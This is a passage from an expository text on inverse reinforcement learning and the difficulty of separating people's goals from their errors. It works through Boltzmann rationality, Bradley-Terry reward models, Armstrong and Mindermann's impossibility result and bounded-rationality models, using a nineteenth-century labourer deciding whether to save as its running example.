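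However, the sign of the difference is the same for every positive β. Whenever he chooses one option more than half the time, the logarithm of the ratio is positive, so that option must have the higher reward. A β of zero predicts 50 choices of each kind and can't explain the 80. Only a negative β would make saving the better option, and it would mean that he tends to pick whatever is worse for him. Designers rule out a negative β in advance, although his behaviour is consistent with one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result of this kind.

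Random slips can help the designer. A labourer who never slipped would spend on every payday whether spending was slightly better or far better for him. If he slips on a fifth of paydays, a designer who knows β can also infer how much better spending is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing about which of many possible reward functions is correct, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify it completely.

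Jevons expected accidental causes to cancel out in the average, but he thought discounting pulled everyone's choices the same way. The Boltzmann model accounts only for accidental errors. Suppose the dinner is worth 2 to the labourer and the savings will be worth 3 when he uses them, but his q is one fifth, so the savings count for only 0.6 when he chooses. If β is 1, he acts on a difference of 1.4 in favour of the dinner and spends on about 80 percent of paydays. A system that uses the Boltzmann model without allowing for q will infer that spending is better for him by about 1.4, although by Jevons's standard saving is better for him by 1.

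Collecting more data does not help. After 100 paydays, the designer's estimate of β times the difference is 1.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.90 to 1.88. After 10,000 paydays at the same rate, the interval is 1.34 to 1.44. She becomes more certain that he prefers spending, but she has precisely measured only the sum of his preference and his short-sightedness.

She would reach the same wrong conclusion about a whole town if everyone in it were short-sighted in this way. Letting β differ between people would change her estimate of how strongly each of them prefers spending, but she would still conclude that they prefer it.

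### Comparing two answers

Developers of language models often rely on a two-option version of the same formula. They show a person two answers to a question and ask which is better. They then use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for fitting the scores is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

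P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1. If 80 of 100 people choose answer A, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 4, just as they did for the labourer. If A is fluent but contains a wrong figure that most people miss, while B is clumsy but correct, the reward model will learn to score A higher. Hiring another thousand people who miss the same figure will not correct the error.

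The formula also does not distinguish between disagreement and error. It gives the same scores whether each person would pick A four times out of five, or 80 people always pick A and 20 always pick B. The people making the comparisons are usually following the developer's instructions about what counts as a good answer, so their choices are only indirectly about their own welfare.

Some newer methods do not use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (2023), trains the language model directly on the comparisons but still uses the Bradley-Terry formula. For mathematics and programming, developers can also replace human comparisons with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This avoids the problem in those fields, but no such check exists for whether the labourer should have saved his shilling.

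### Wrong about options, information or plans

A model of human choice is misspecified if it excludes the way people really choose. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe how misspecification can lead IRL to infer the wrong values. They examine the designer's assumptions about a person's actions, information and long-term plans.

If the designer thinks that someone can take an action when he can't, she may infer that he strongly values not taking it. This error is especially severe under the Boltzmann model, in which the difference in reward between two options is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their choice probabilities. Suppose no bank near the labourer accepts small deposits, and the designer doesn't know this. She sees him save on none of 100 paydays. The ratio of not saving to saving is 100 to 0, so no finite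 difference in reward fits his behaviour best. Her starting assumptions may keep the estimate finite, but he will still appear to hate saving.

Even deciding what counts as an action can require a judgement about the person. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a system learning from a video in which someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on what went on in his mind beforehand, which the video doesn't show. A designer who uses standard software to label the actions adopts its classification without having examined it.

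Mistakes about information are probably more common. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the designer assumes he knew it was closed, IRL will infer that he wanted something else, such as a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. In another example, a person keeps forgetting his passwords, and a system that watches his typing infers that he likes resetting them.

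*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most people would say she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, but she might have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Shah and colleagues point out that assuming random error gives no way to choose between these explanations. People choose the first because they know students tend to underestimate how long a paper will take.

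Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 whichever day she does it, and the reward for finishing falls very slightly with each day of delay. Someone who never made mistakes would either do the task on the first day or never do it.

Someone who cares about a task could still put it off. Suppose finishing is worth 3 to Alice, the effort of working subtracts 1, and she gives anything that happens after today half weight. Ignoring the small penalty for delay, working today seems worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while working tomorrow seems worth half of 3 − 1, which is 1. So she waits, and the next day she faces the same comparison. On the ninth day her only alternative is to get nothing, so she does the work.

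Steinhardt and Evans gave her choices to a model that assumed she was optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, the model gave a very high probability that finishing wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finished on the ninth day, the model treated the whole sequence as very noisy, and its estimate of the reward returned to roughly where it had started. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that she gave extra weight to the present, never gave a high probability that she didn't care about finishing.

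The kind of records the designer has can also mislead her. Website owners often have brief snapshots of many users and seldom a full history of one. Suppose a savings club reports that a fifth of its members make a deposit each week. The same fifth may save every week, or every member may save about one week in five, and the designer can't tell which from the total. Steinhardt and Evans add that even long online records have systematic gaps. They may show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam she was studying for, and people who rarely use computers hardly appear in them.

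### How much harm a wrong model does

Researchers can't easily measure these errors in real people because they have no independent record of a person's reward function. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people whose rewards and biases they chose. Most of the simulated worlds were small and artificial, and one involved driving a car. When a simulated person had a systematic bias, a system that assumed Boltzmann rationality could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

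In one simulation, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The system assumes that she did look ahead. Someone who had would choose the nearby reward only if it was nearly as good as the other, so the system wrongly concludes that it is. Before it watched her, it at least treated the two rewards as equally uncertain.

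These simulations don't show how biased real people are in any particular task. In some tasks, the assumption of near-rationality works quite well. Ziebart and colleagues recorded about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and discarded roughly 30 percent of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest to learn how the drivers weighed road types, speeds, lanes and turns, then tried to predict the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79 percent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72 percent when they predicted the fastest route.

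Taxi drivers know the roads, make similar trips every day and find out quickly when they have chosen badly. A labourer deciding whether to save for old age has none of these advantages. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that noisy rationality explains behaviour better on various data sets, but they think systematic error limits IRL in tasks that people don't find trivial. Even for the taxi drivers, the predicted route matched at least 90 percent of the real one on only 53 percent of trips. The model gives no way to tell whether the drivers who went another way had made a mistake or had a reason missing from the road data.

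Replacing the assumption with a more flexible model can also make results worse. In simulated navigation tasks, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how people plan, including their biases. This sometimes helped, but exact calculations from a slightly wrong model of rationality usually did better, because the network's own inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

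Even good predictions do not show that a system has correctly inferred someone's values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A system that models him as enjoying boredom will predict his actions correctly 99 percent of the time. A system that includes the goal but is slightly wrong about how he pursues it may predict less accurately. But if a shortcut to the goal appears, the first system will predict that he ignores it.

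Testing more situations would expose that mistake, but it would not help with Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if offered a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the risks or think he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations. Steinhardt and Evans argue that people doubt this theory because of what they know about addiction, and that standard IRL would not find Bob's true values even with unlimited data of this kind.

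For a system that only imitates people, this may not matter much. Ziebart and colleagues note that if a model matches the drivers' average mix of roads and turns, it does as well as the drivers by their own standards, even if the weights it assigns to those features are wrong. This assumes that the drivers care only about features in the data and value a route as a weighted sum of them. But a system that imitated the labourer would also spend on 80 paydays out of 100. To advise him on whether to change, it needs an estimate of what he gains from the dinner and from the savings, and errors in that estimate would carry over into the advice.

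## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

To infer what the labourer gains from dinners and savings, a designer has to know how well he plans. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that she cannot learn both his goals and his way of planning from his behaviour alone, however much of it she records. She must also assume something about what he wants or how he errs.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

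They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and p turns a reward function into a policy π, errors included. A pair is compatible with a policy if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those goals and that way of planning would behave exactly as the policy specifies.

They make the designer's task as easy as possible by assuming she knows the whole policy. She knows what the labourer does on payday and what he would do if his mill closed or his rent doubled. She can already predict all his actions, so she would learn nothing by watching him longer. She only has to work out which pair produced the policy.

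Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. A labourer who spends his wages every payday could therefore have any goals, including a strong desire to save.

Nobody would believe in such a planner, but more familiar ones cause the same problem. Take the labourer who has 21 shillings for three weeks and spends 12, then 6, then 3. Let the benefit of spending c shillings in a week be ln c. At least three pairs fit:

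| Planner | Reward function | How to serve that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound: gets the most reward he can | ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ¼ ln c₃ | Leave him alone |
| Short-sighted: halves the weight of each later week | ln c₁ + ln c₂ + ln c₃ | Help him spend 7 shillings a week |
| Perverse: gets the least reward he can | −(ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ¼ ln c₃) | Leave him penniless in at least one week |

All three predict the same spending whatever sum he starts with, just as different mixtures of risk and discounting fit the same spending in Jevons's equations. The advice in the last row is absurd, but his behaviour provides no evidence against it.

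Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Doubling every reward does not change which option is better. When several reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal, a designer can sometimes narrow them down by watching the person in different environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work that did this. But the method works only if the designer knows the planner. Otherwise, the designer just sees more of the policy in each new environment, and every reward function can still be paired with some planner that would produce it.

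The same gap appears if she reasons with probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains the policy, she needs

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners and P(p) is how probable she thought each planner was before she saw any behaviour. Without P(p), she can't calculate the left-hand side. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

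The harm from a wrong answer can be measured as regret, the difference between the best result a system could have achieved for someone and the result it did achieve. Suppose a system must either spend a shilling on the labourer's dinner or save it for him, and the value of each option to him could be anywhere from −1 to 1. If the system always buys the dinner, its regret could be as high as 2, because the dinner might be worth −1 and the savings 1. Tossing a coin limits its expected regret to at most 1, which is the lowest maximum any method can achieve.

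Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to extend this to longer series of decisions. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that the person's behaviour can't rule out. This worst case may be very unlikely, but to call it unlikely, the designer needs a view about planners that doesn't come from the behaviour.

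### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. An explanation in which a planner ignores its own goals looks contrived, so one might expect this rule to exclude it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a complete description of something. A million nines have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves.

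By this measure, three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple. For a labourer who spends every payday, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | What a system serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows his policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It has no reason to do anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what he does, 0 for anything else | Keep him spending |
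| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what he does, 0 for anything else | Stop him spending |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The first two imply that he never makes a mistake, and the third that he always does.

Degenerate pairs are simple because a few lines of code can build them from any compatible pair of planner and reward function. If the shortest program for any compatible pair is 100,000 bits long, a programmer can add lines that apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy, then build a degenerate pair from that policy. If those lines take 200 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 100,200 bits. A degenerate pair is therefore close to the minimum length, whatever that minimum is.

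Negating both the planner and the reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person with the opposite goals and the opposite way of planning behaves identically. Describing the reversed pair takes only a few more symbols, so favouring simpler explanations hardly helps to distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

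These proofs need a condition on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if it can turn any pair into the degenerate pairs, or reverse it, by adding at most c bits, where c is small. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since finding the best action takes only a short loop. But how small c must be is a matter of judgement.

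A designer might try to fix the razor by also penalising slow programs. The greedy planner seems slow because it runs the whole policy for every possible action it checks, but a programmer can have it detect this kind of reward function and run the policy just once. Penalising only complicated planners or only complicated goals also fails, because each degenerate pair has nearly all of its complexity in one half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in some situations with the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

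### The part that is only a conjecture

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible. Occam's razor would mislead a designer only if the pair that people consider reasonable were clearly more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is but do not prove it, partly because nobody has an exact definition of "reasonable".

They give three arguments. First, a reasonable pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs do not have to account for such details. Second, people disagree about what is rational, so any particular pair depends on judgments that the policy does not settle. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked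 for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and have not found one.

A critic can accept the proofs and still think that Occam's razor works. The labourer's policy is very complex, because a brain produced it. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces it does so by representing his real goals and his real biases. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain the reasonable one. That slight difference could be enough, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. An explanation that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

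None of the three arguments rules this out. They show that a reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the simplest way to reproduce the policy. The long search is also weak evidence, since physicists are still searching for the laws of nature, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Degenerate theories are possible in physics too, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

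The comparison with physics is limited. A designer can test her account of the labourer's policy by its predictions, as a physicist tests a theory, but dividing the policy into goals and errors adds no predictions about what he will do. The policy also already includes what he would do if things were different, so she doesn't need the division to learn that. This answers the critic who might reply that physicists separate laws from starting conditions to learn what would have happened in different circumstances.

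The brain may also have no separate planner and reward function. The shortest program would then have parts that correspond to neither, and someone would still have to decide which parts to respect and which to correct.

The conjecture therefore remains open and is much less secure than the proofs. The reversed pair is harder to rule out, because it is so close in length to the original that a small change of programming language could make either one shorter. A designer can exclude it by assuming that people do not consistently pursue the opposite of what they want. Almost everyone would accept that assumption about people, but it does not follow from the razor.

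### Evidence from outside behaviour

The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so evidence from evolution might still help separate goals from errors. If some apparent errors were the best use of a limited brain in the environments where humans evolved, researchers could work out the planner from theory. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also reject its assumption that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for. A labourer who marries late so that he can afford to feed his children, for example, is not trying to have as many descendants as possible.

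A related approach treats errors as the result of saving effort. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models someone who decides how much to find out before he acts, when attention takes effort. By comparing his choices in several environments, an analyst can find a range of possible combinations of what he wants and how much effort attention takes him. A labourer who never compares savings clubs may care little about interest, or he may find their rules exhausting to read. The method also assumes that the person weighs the effort of attention against its benefits as well as possible, so it rules out some errors in advance.

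Neuroscientists could try to look inside the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game between Alice and Bob to show why this might help. Only one unlikely hand could beat Alice's, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see which calculation she had made.

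This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program stand for. A programmer may have labelled one number "chance of winning", but a brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist who finds two signals in the labourer's brain when he passes a savings club still has to decide which is a desire and which is a miscalculation. Watching Alice play other hands would also help, especially if she knew Bob's cards, but the observer would then be assuming that she plays sensibly in those hands.

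Researchers can also study tasks in which they already know what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn how people turn goals into behaviour, and describes earlier work that estimated drivers' skill using the knowledge that they did not want to hit obstacles. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a similar case in which a server earns a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. If researchers know the reward and place some limits on the form that beliefs can take, they can work out what the server believes. These are good methods, but they rely on the researchers' premise that drivers don't want to crash and servers want to win. Applying the results to other tasks requires a further assumption, such as that someone plans his savings the same way he drives.

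The same paper reports that researchers can recover both rewards and discount factors by observing experts who plan over different lengths of time. Economists usually cannot recover both from a single decision-maker. However, the method requires researchers to decide beforehand who counts as an expert.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, relax that requirement by studying someone who chooses badly at first and improves. In one version, his average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, he becomes Boltzmann-rational. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring his goals and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their assumptions fit taxi drivers, who can learn from repeated choices, better than someone who has only one chance to save for old age.

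### How people read one another

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem. They say it applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share some assumptions about what counts as a goal or an error that they could not have learned from observed behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. For example, when a man puts his hand on a hot stove and pulls it away shouting, everyone concludes that he touched it by accident, without considering that he might love pain and have pulled his hand away by mistake.

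Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that a designer does not have to specify everything about a person's goals, because a few well-chosen assumptions may be enough for a system to infer the rest from data. They leave identifying those assumptions to later work.

Shared assumptions can still be false or unfair. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who divides a policy into goals and errors also reveals something about their own culture, personality and history. They cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture also differ. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked participants about a well-known puzzle in decision theory, the participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

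Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss Jevons or his contemporaries, but their remark describes the dispute between Greg and Mill quite well. A reader who knew only how Irish tenants behaved could not have predicted that Greg would blame the tenants and Mill the landownership system, but a reader who knew the two writers might have. Even if every observer in a London club had agreed with Greg, that would have shown only that they shared an assumption.

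*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether a reward function exists. It argues that IRL treats facts about how people behave as standards for how an AI system should behave, and that this is Hume's gap "presented as a modeling choice". If some values can't be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then no single function describes what a person wants. Infante and colleagues raised a similar doubt with SuperReasoner, who might have no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment.

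*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the maximum entropy model can explain any policy in which every action has some chance of happening. A designer will therefore always find a reward function that fits a person who behaves this way, so finding one does not show that the person has one.

### When the assumption is nearly right

Designers have to assume something about how people plan, and they know that their models are too simple. Skalse and Abate have examined mathematically whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goals.

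Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first asked when a wrong model of behaviour still leads to an equivalent reward function. The model in which people never make mistakes tolerates no error, but the Boltzmann model tolerates some. If the designer only wants to know which policy is best for a person, the Boltzmann model is good enough as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If she wants to rank all the policies the person could follow, she can be wrong only about the rationality parameter. A short-sighted labourer who spends on most paydays when saving would be better for him fails even the weaker condition.

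Both results assume that the designer has the right discount factor and knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens if she is slightly wrong. It measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

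The labourer shows how this happens. Suppose a designer assumes a weekly discount factor of 0.90 and finds a reward function that fits his choices. She could add 90 points to a payday on which he saves and subtract 100 points a week later. The altered function fits equally well, because 100 points a week away are worth 90 today. In general, she can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ gives any number she likes to each state. Here Φ is 100 when he has savings and zero when he has none. Researchers call this potential shaping, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that even unlimited data on his behaviour can't remove the ambiguity.

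The ambiguity is harmless if 0.90 is correct. But if his true discount factor is 0.91, the 100 points are worth 91 today, and the altered function rates saving one point lower than the original does. With 9,000 and 10,000 points, the difference is 100 points. The designer is off by only 0.01, but shaping can magnify the effect without limit, and his behaviour gives her no reason to choose the smaller numbers.

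Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about the consequences of actions. If the designer is even slightly wrong about the chance that a savings club will fail, she again loses any guarantee below 0.5. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about the world, since different beliefs can fit the same past behaviour and lead to different actions when circumstances change.

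Small errors in the record of behaviour can also reverse the preference inferred from it. A man who spends on 501 of 1,000 paydays and one who spends on 499 behave almost identically, but the Boltzmann model gives them opposite preferences. Confusing the two would do little harm, because someone so evenly divided loses little either way. Skalse and Abate's distance measure ignores how much is at stake, which makes some of their results look more alarming than they are.

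Skalse and Abate's guarantees also have to hold for every possible reward function. A designer who prefers small, simple reward functions would probably never choose the one with 10,000 points, and Skalse and Abate accept that considering fewer reward functions may avoid some of their negative results. But she has to be sure that she has not excluded the true one. A benefit now followed by a slightly larger loss later is common in real life, as with a loan.

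Skalse and Abate conclude that designers should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, check the reward functions they obtain and combine behaviour with other evidence. Their theorem about discount factors covers people who discount the future at a constant rate. They leave open whether it also holds for people who give extra weight to the present, as much research suggests most people do.

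## Modelling bounded rationality

A designer who can't tell people's goals from their errors by watching them can decide in advance which errors to consider. She includes each one in her model of how people plan, then infers goals and errors together. Researchers have tried this mostly with temptation, false beliefs and limited thinking time. All three are forms of bounded rationality, or decision-making limited by time, knowledge, attention or self-control.

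The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(goals, errors | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goals, errors) × P(goals, errors)

The probability of each combination of goals and errors depends on how well it predicted the behaviour and how probable the designer thought it was beforehand.

Suppose an observer considers three descriptions of a labourer and gives each a probability of one third. She sees him spend his spare shilling on payday. The following Monday, he asks his employer to hold back a shilling from his next wages.

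| Description | Chance that he spends | Chance that he makes the request | Probability after he spends | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the dinner | 80% | 5% | 44% | 7% |
| Prefers saving but gives in to temptation | 80% | 60% | 44% | 89% |
| Prefers saving and usually manages it | 20% | 10% | 11% | 4% |

The first two descriptions predict his spending equally well, but the designer can tell them apart by his request, because a man who would rather have the dinner has little reason to make it. But she supplied the chances in the table herself, and she avoids the result that any goal fits any behaviour only because she left most possible planners off her list. If the labourer prefers the dinner and made the request to please his wife, she will misread him.

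### Temptation and detours

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied this method to people who give in to temptation or have false beliefs. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at a delay of d counts for

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value. The number k sets how steeply the person discounts. If k is 1 and d is in days, he prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to him today. But he prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, he changes his mind and takes the $100. This never happens under exponential discounting, in which each extra day reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

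A person who discounts hyperbolically may be a sophisticated planner, who correctly predicts that she will change her mind, or a naive one, who expects her future self to weigh things as she does now.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with people walking through a grid of streets to find a place to eat. Suppose donuts are worth 6 to a walker, a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 11, k is 1, and d is measured in steps. One donut shop is four steps away, and another branch is five steps away in a different direction, beside the short route to the cafe.

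| Destination | Steps from the start | Value seen from the start | Value seen one step from the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First donut shop | 4 | 1.20 | – |
| Second donut shop | 5 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Cafe by the short route | 7 | 1.38 | 2.75 |
| Cafe by a longer route | 8 | 1.22 | – |

Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the short route. When she is one step from the second donut shop, the donuts seem better to her than the cafe, so she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, wants the same things. She foresees that the short route would end in donuts, which are worth only 1.00 to her at the start, so she takes the longer route and reaches the cafe.

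A designer can infer how much Beth values the cafe from her detour. If the cafe were worth less than 10.8 to her, she would have gone straight to the first donut shop. If it were worth more than 12, she could have walked past the donuts without giving in. She therefore values the cafe between 1.8 and 2 times as much as the donuts. Similarly, when a labourer walks home the long way to avoid the public house, his choice is evidence that he would rather not drink.

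But people can give this evidence only if they have a way to avoid temptation. Without the longer route, Beth would go to the first donut shop, just as someone who likes donuts best would. A labourer who knows he will spend whatever money he carries, and has nowhere to lock it away, may also give no sign that he wanted to save.

In the full model, each restaurant has an immediate and a delayed value, so donuts can be tempting on arrival and disappointing soon afterwards. Evans and colleagues also do not assume in advance how strongly the walker discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, how random her choices are or what she believes. Before seeing her choices, they treat all values within set limits as equally likely, and they use a computer to work through a grid of combinations.

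Beth may also have taken the detour because of a false belief. The longer route passes a noodle shop, which may have been closed without her knowing. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew that it was closed. The model assigns a probability to each of these possibilities, as well as to temptation and random error.

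### Comparison with human judges

To test the model, Evans and colleagues showed similar routes to people. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information. They had also seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated several explanations of either Alice's route or Beth's. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

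In the second experiment, participants did not know what the walker liked or believed. Thirty-one wrote explanations for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The model's three leading explanations for each route matched the participants', and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. In the model, temptation ranked lower because it produces these routes only if the walker's values fall within a narrow range, as in the example above.

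In the third experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose donuts twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to reach the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of participants thought so too. A model in which preferences stay fixed inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise.

The two figures are close, but the first is one model's degree of confidence, while the second is a split of 27 people against 23, which could easily have arisen by chance if people in general were evenly divided. The result does count against the idea that people assume someone values most whatever she chooses most often. Evans and colleagues also accept that researchers need a better standard than human judgement for testing such models.

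### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to decide which biases to include. Shah and colleagues instead tried two methods for learning how people plan from data. Both assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The first also assumes that researchers know what the person wants in some of those tasks. The system learns how the person plans in those tasks, then uses this to infer what they want in the others. The second method needs no known goals but assumes that the person's planning is close to optimal. The system starts with a planner trained on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the inferred goals together.

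They tested both methods on simulated people moving through random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Some of these people were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and some saw only nearby rewards. Others were overconfident that each move would go as planned, or not confident enough. A sixth kind was optimal, and each kind had a second version that chose with random noise. Shah and colleagues then planned routes using the inferred goals and measured what percentage of the possible reward those routes collected. Averaging their results over the six kinds of people gives:

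| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumes optimal choices | 87 | 47 |
| Neural network, assumes Boltzmann choices | 75 | 85 |
| Neural network, learns biases from known goals | 87 | 92 |
| Neural network, starts near optimal and adjusts | 87 | 86 |
| Exact calculation, ignores biases | 96 | 48 |

When people chose without noise, learning their biases did no better on average than assuming that they chose optimally. Replacing the neural network with an exact calculation added about nine points, even though the calculation ignored every bias. Because the network is inaccurate, Shah and colleagues conclude that the approach is not yet practical.

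However, the results for people whose choices were noisy support the opposite conclusion. The exact calculation did badly, presumably because it treated random slips as deliberate, while both learning methods did well. Real people do slip, so the case against learning their biases is weaker than the comparison without noise suggests.

The second method also depended heavily on its initial training on optimal behaviour. When Shah and colleagues removed that training, acting on the inferred goals yielded at most 2.6 percent of the possible reward, and one version scored below zero. Without it, nothing in the method favours a person's goals over their exact opposite.

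### When errors are informative

Chan and colleagues found that both systematic errors and random slips can reveal more about a person's goals than perfect planning does, provided that the system inferring those goals knows exactly how the person errs. In one simulation, a driver wants to merge between two cars and keep up her speed. The system knows her goals except for how much she cares about speed, which has four equally likely values.

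A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much she values speed, so the system can learn almost nothing about that value from her behaviour. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if she values speed little, but leaves the road to overtake if she values it a lot. Chan and colleagues measured the system's error by its log loss, which is lower when the system gives the true value a higher probability. The log loss was 1.383 for the far-sighted driver, about the same as guessing among the four possible values, and 0.690 for the short-sighted one, roughly equivalent to giving the true value a probability of one half.

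The practical gain was smaller. Chan and colleagues inferred each driver's goals with another method that produces a single best estimate, then planned driving using those goals. The resulting driving scored 0.94 for the driver who planned three steps ahead and 0.86 for the one who planned seven, where 1 is the best possible score.

The system in these tests knew how far ahead the driver planned. A wrong assumption about how someone chooses can lead to serious errors. Suppose that saving would be better for the labourer, but he is short-sighted and spends on eight of ten paydays. A designer starts out thinking that spending and saving are equally likely to be better for him. If she assumes that people choose the better option 80 percent of the time, his choices will lead her to favour spending by odds of 4,096 to 1, which is further from the truth than the even odds she started with.

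Now suppose she assumes that people are short-sighted. She expects a man who would gain from saving to spend on 70 percent of paydays, and a man who would gain from spending to do so on 95 percent. The 70 percent figure is too low for this labourer, but after the same ten paydays she correctly favours the view that he would gain from saving, with a probability of about 76 percent.

Chan and colleagues similarly found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the biases did when the system modelled them correctly. But in many cases the system only needed to know the type of bias, even if it was wrong about the strength. That is encouraging for designers who know roughly how people err, although they cannot use it to determine whether a particular labourer is short-sighted.

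### Limited time to think

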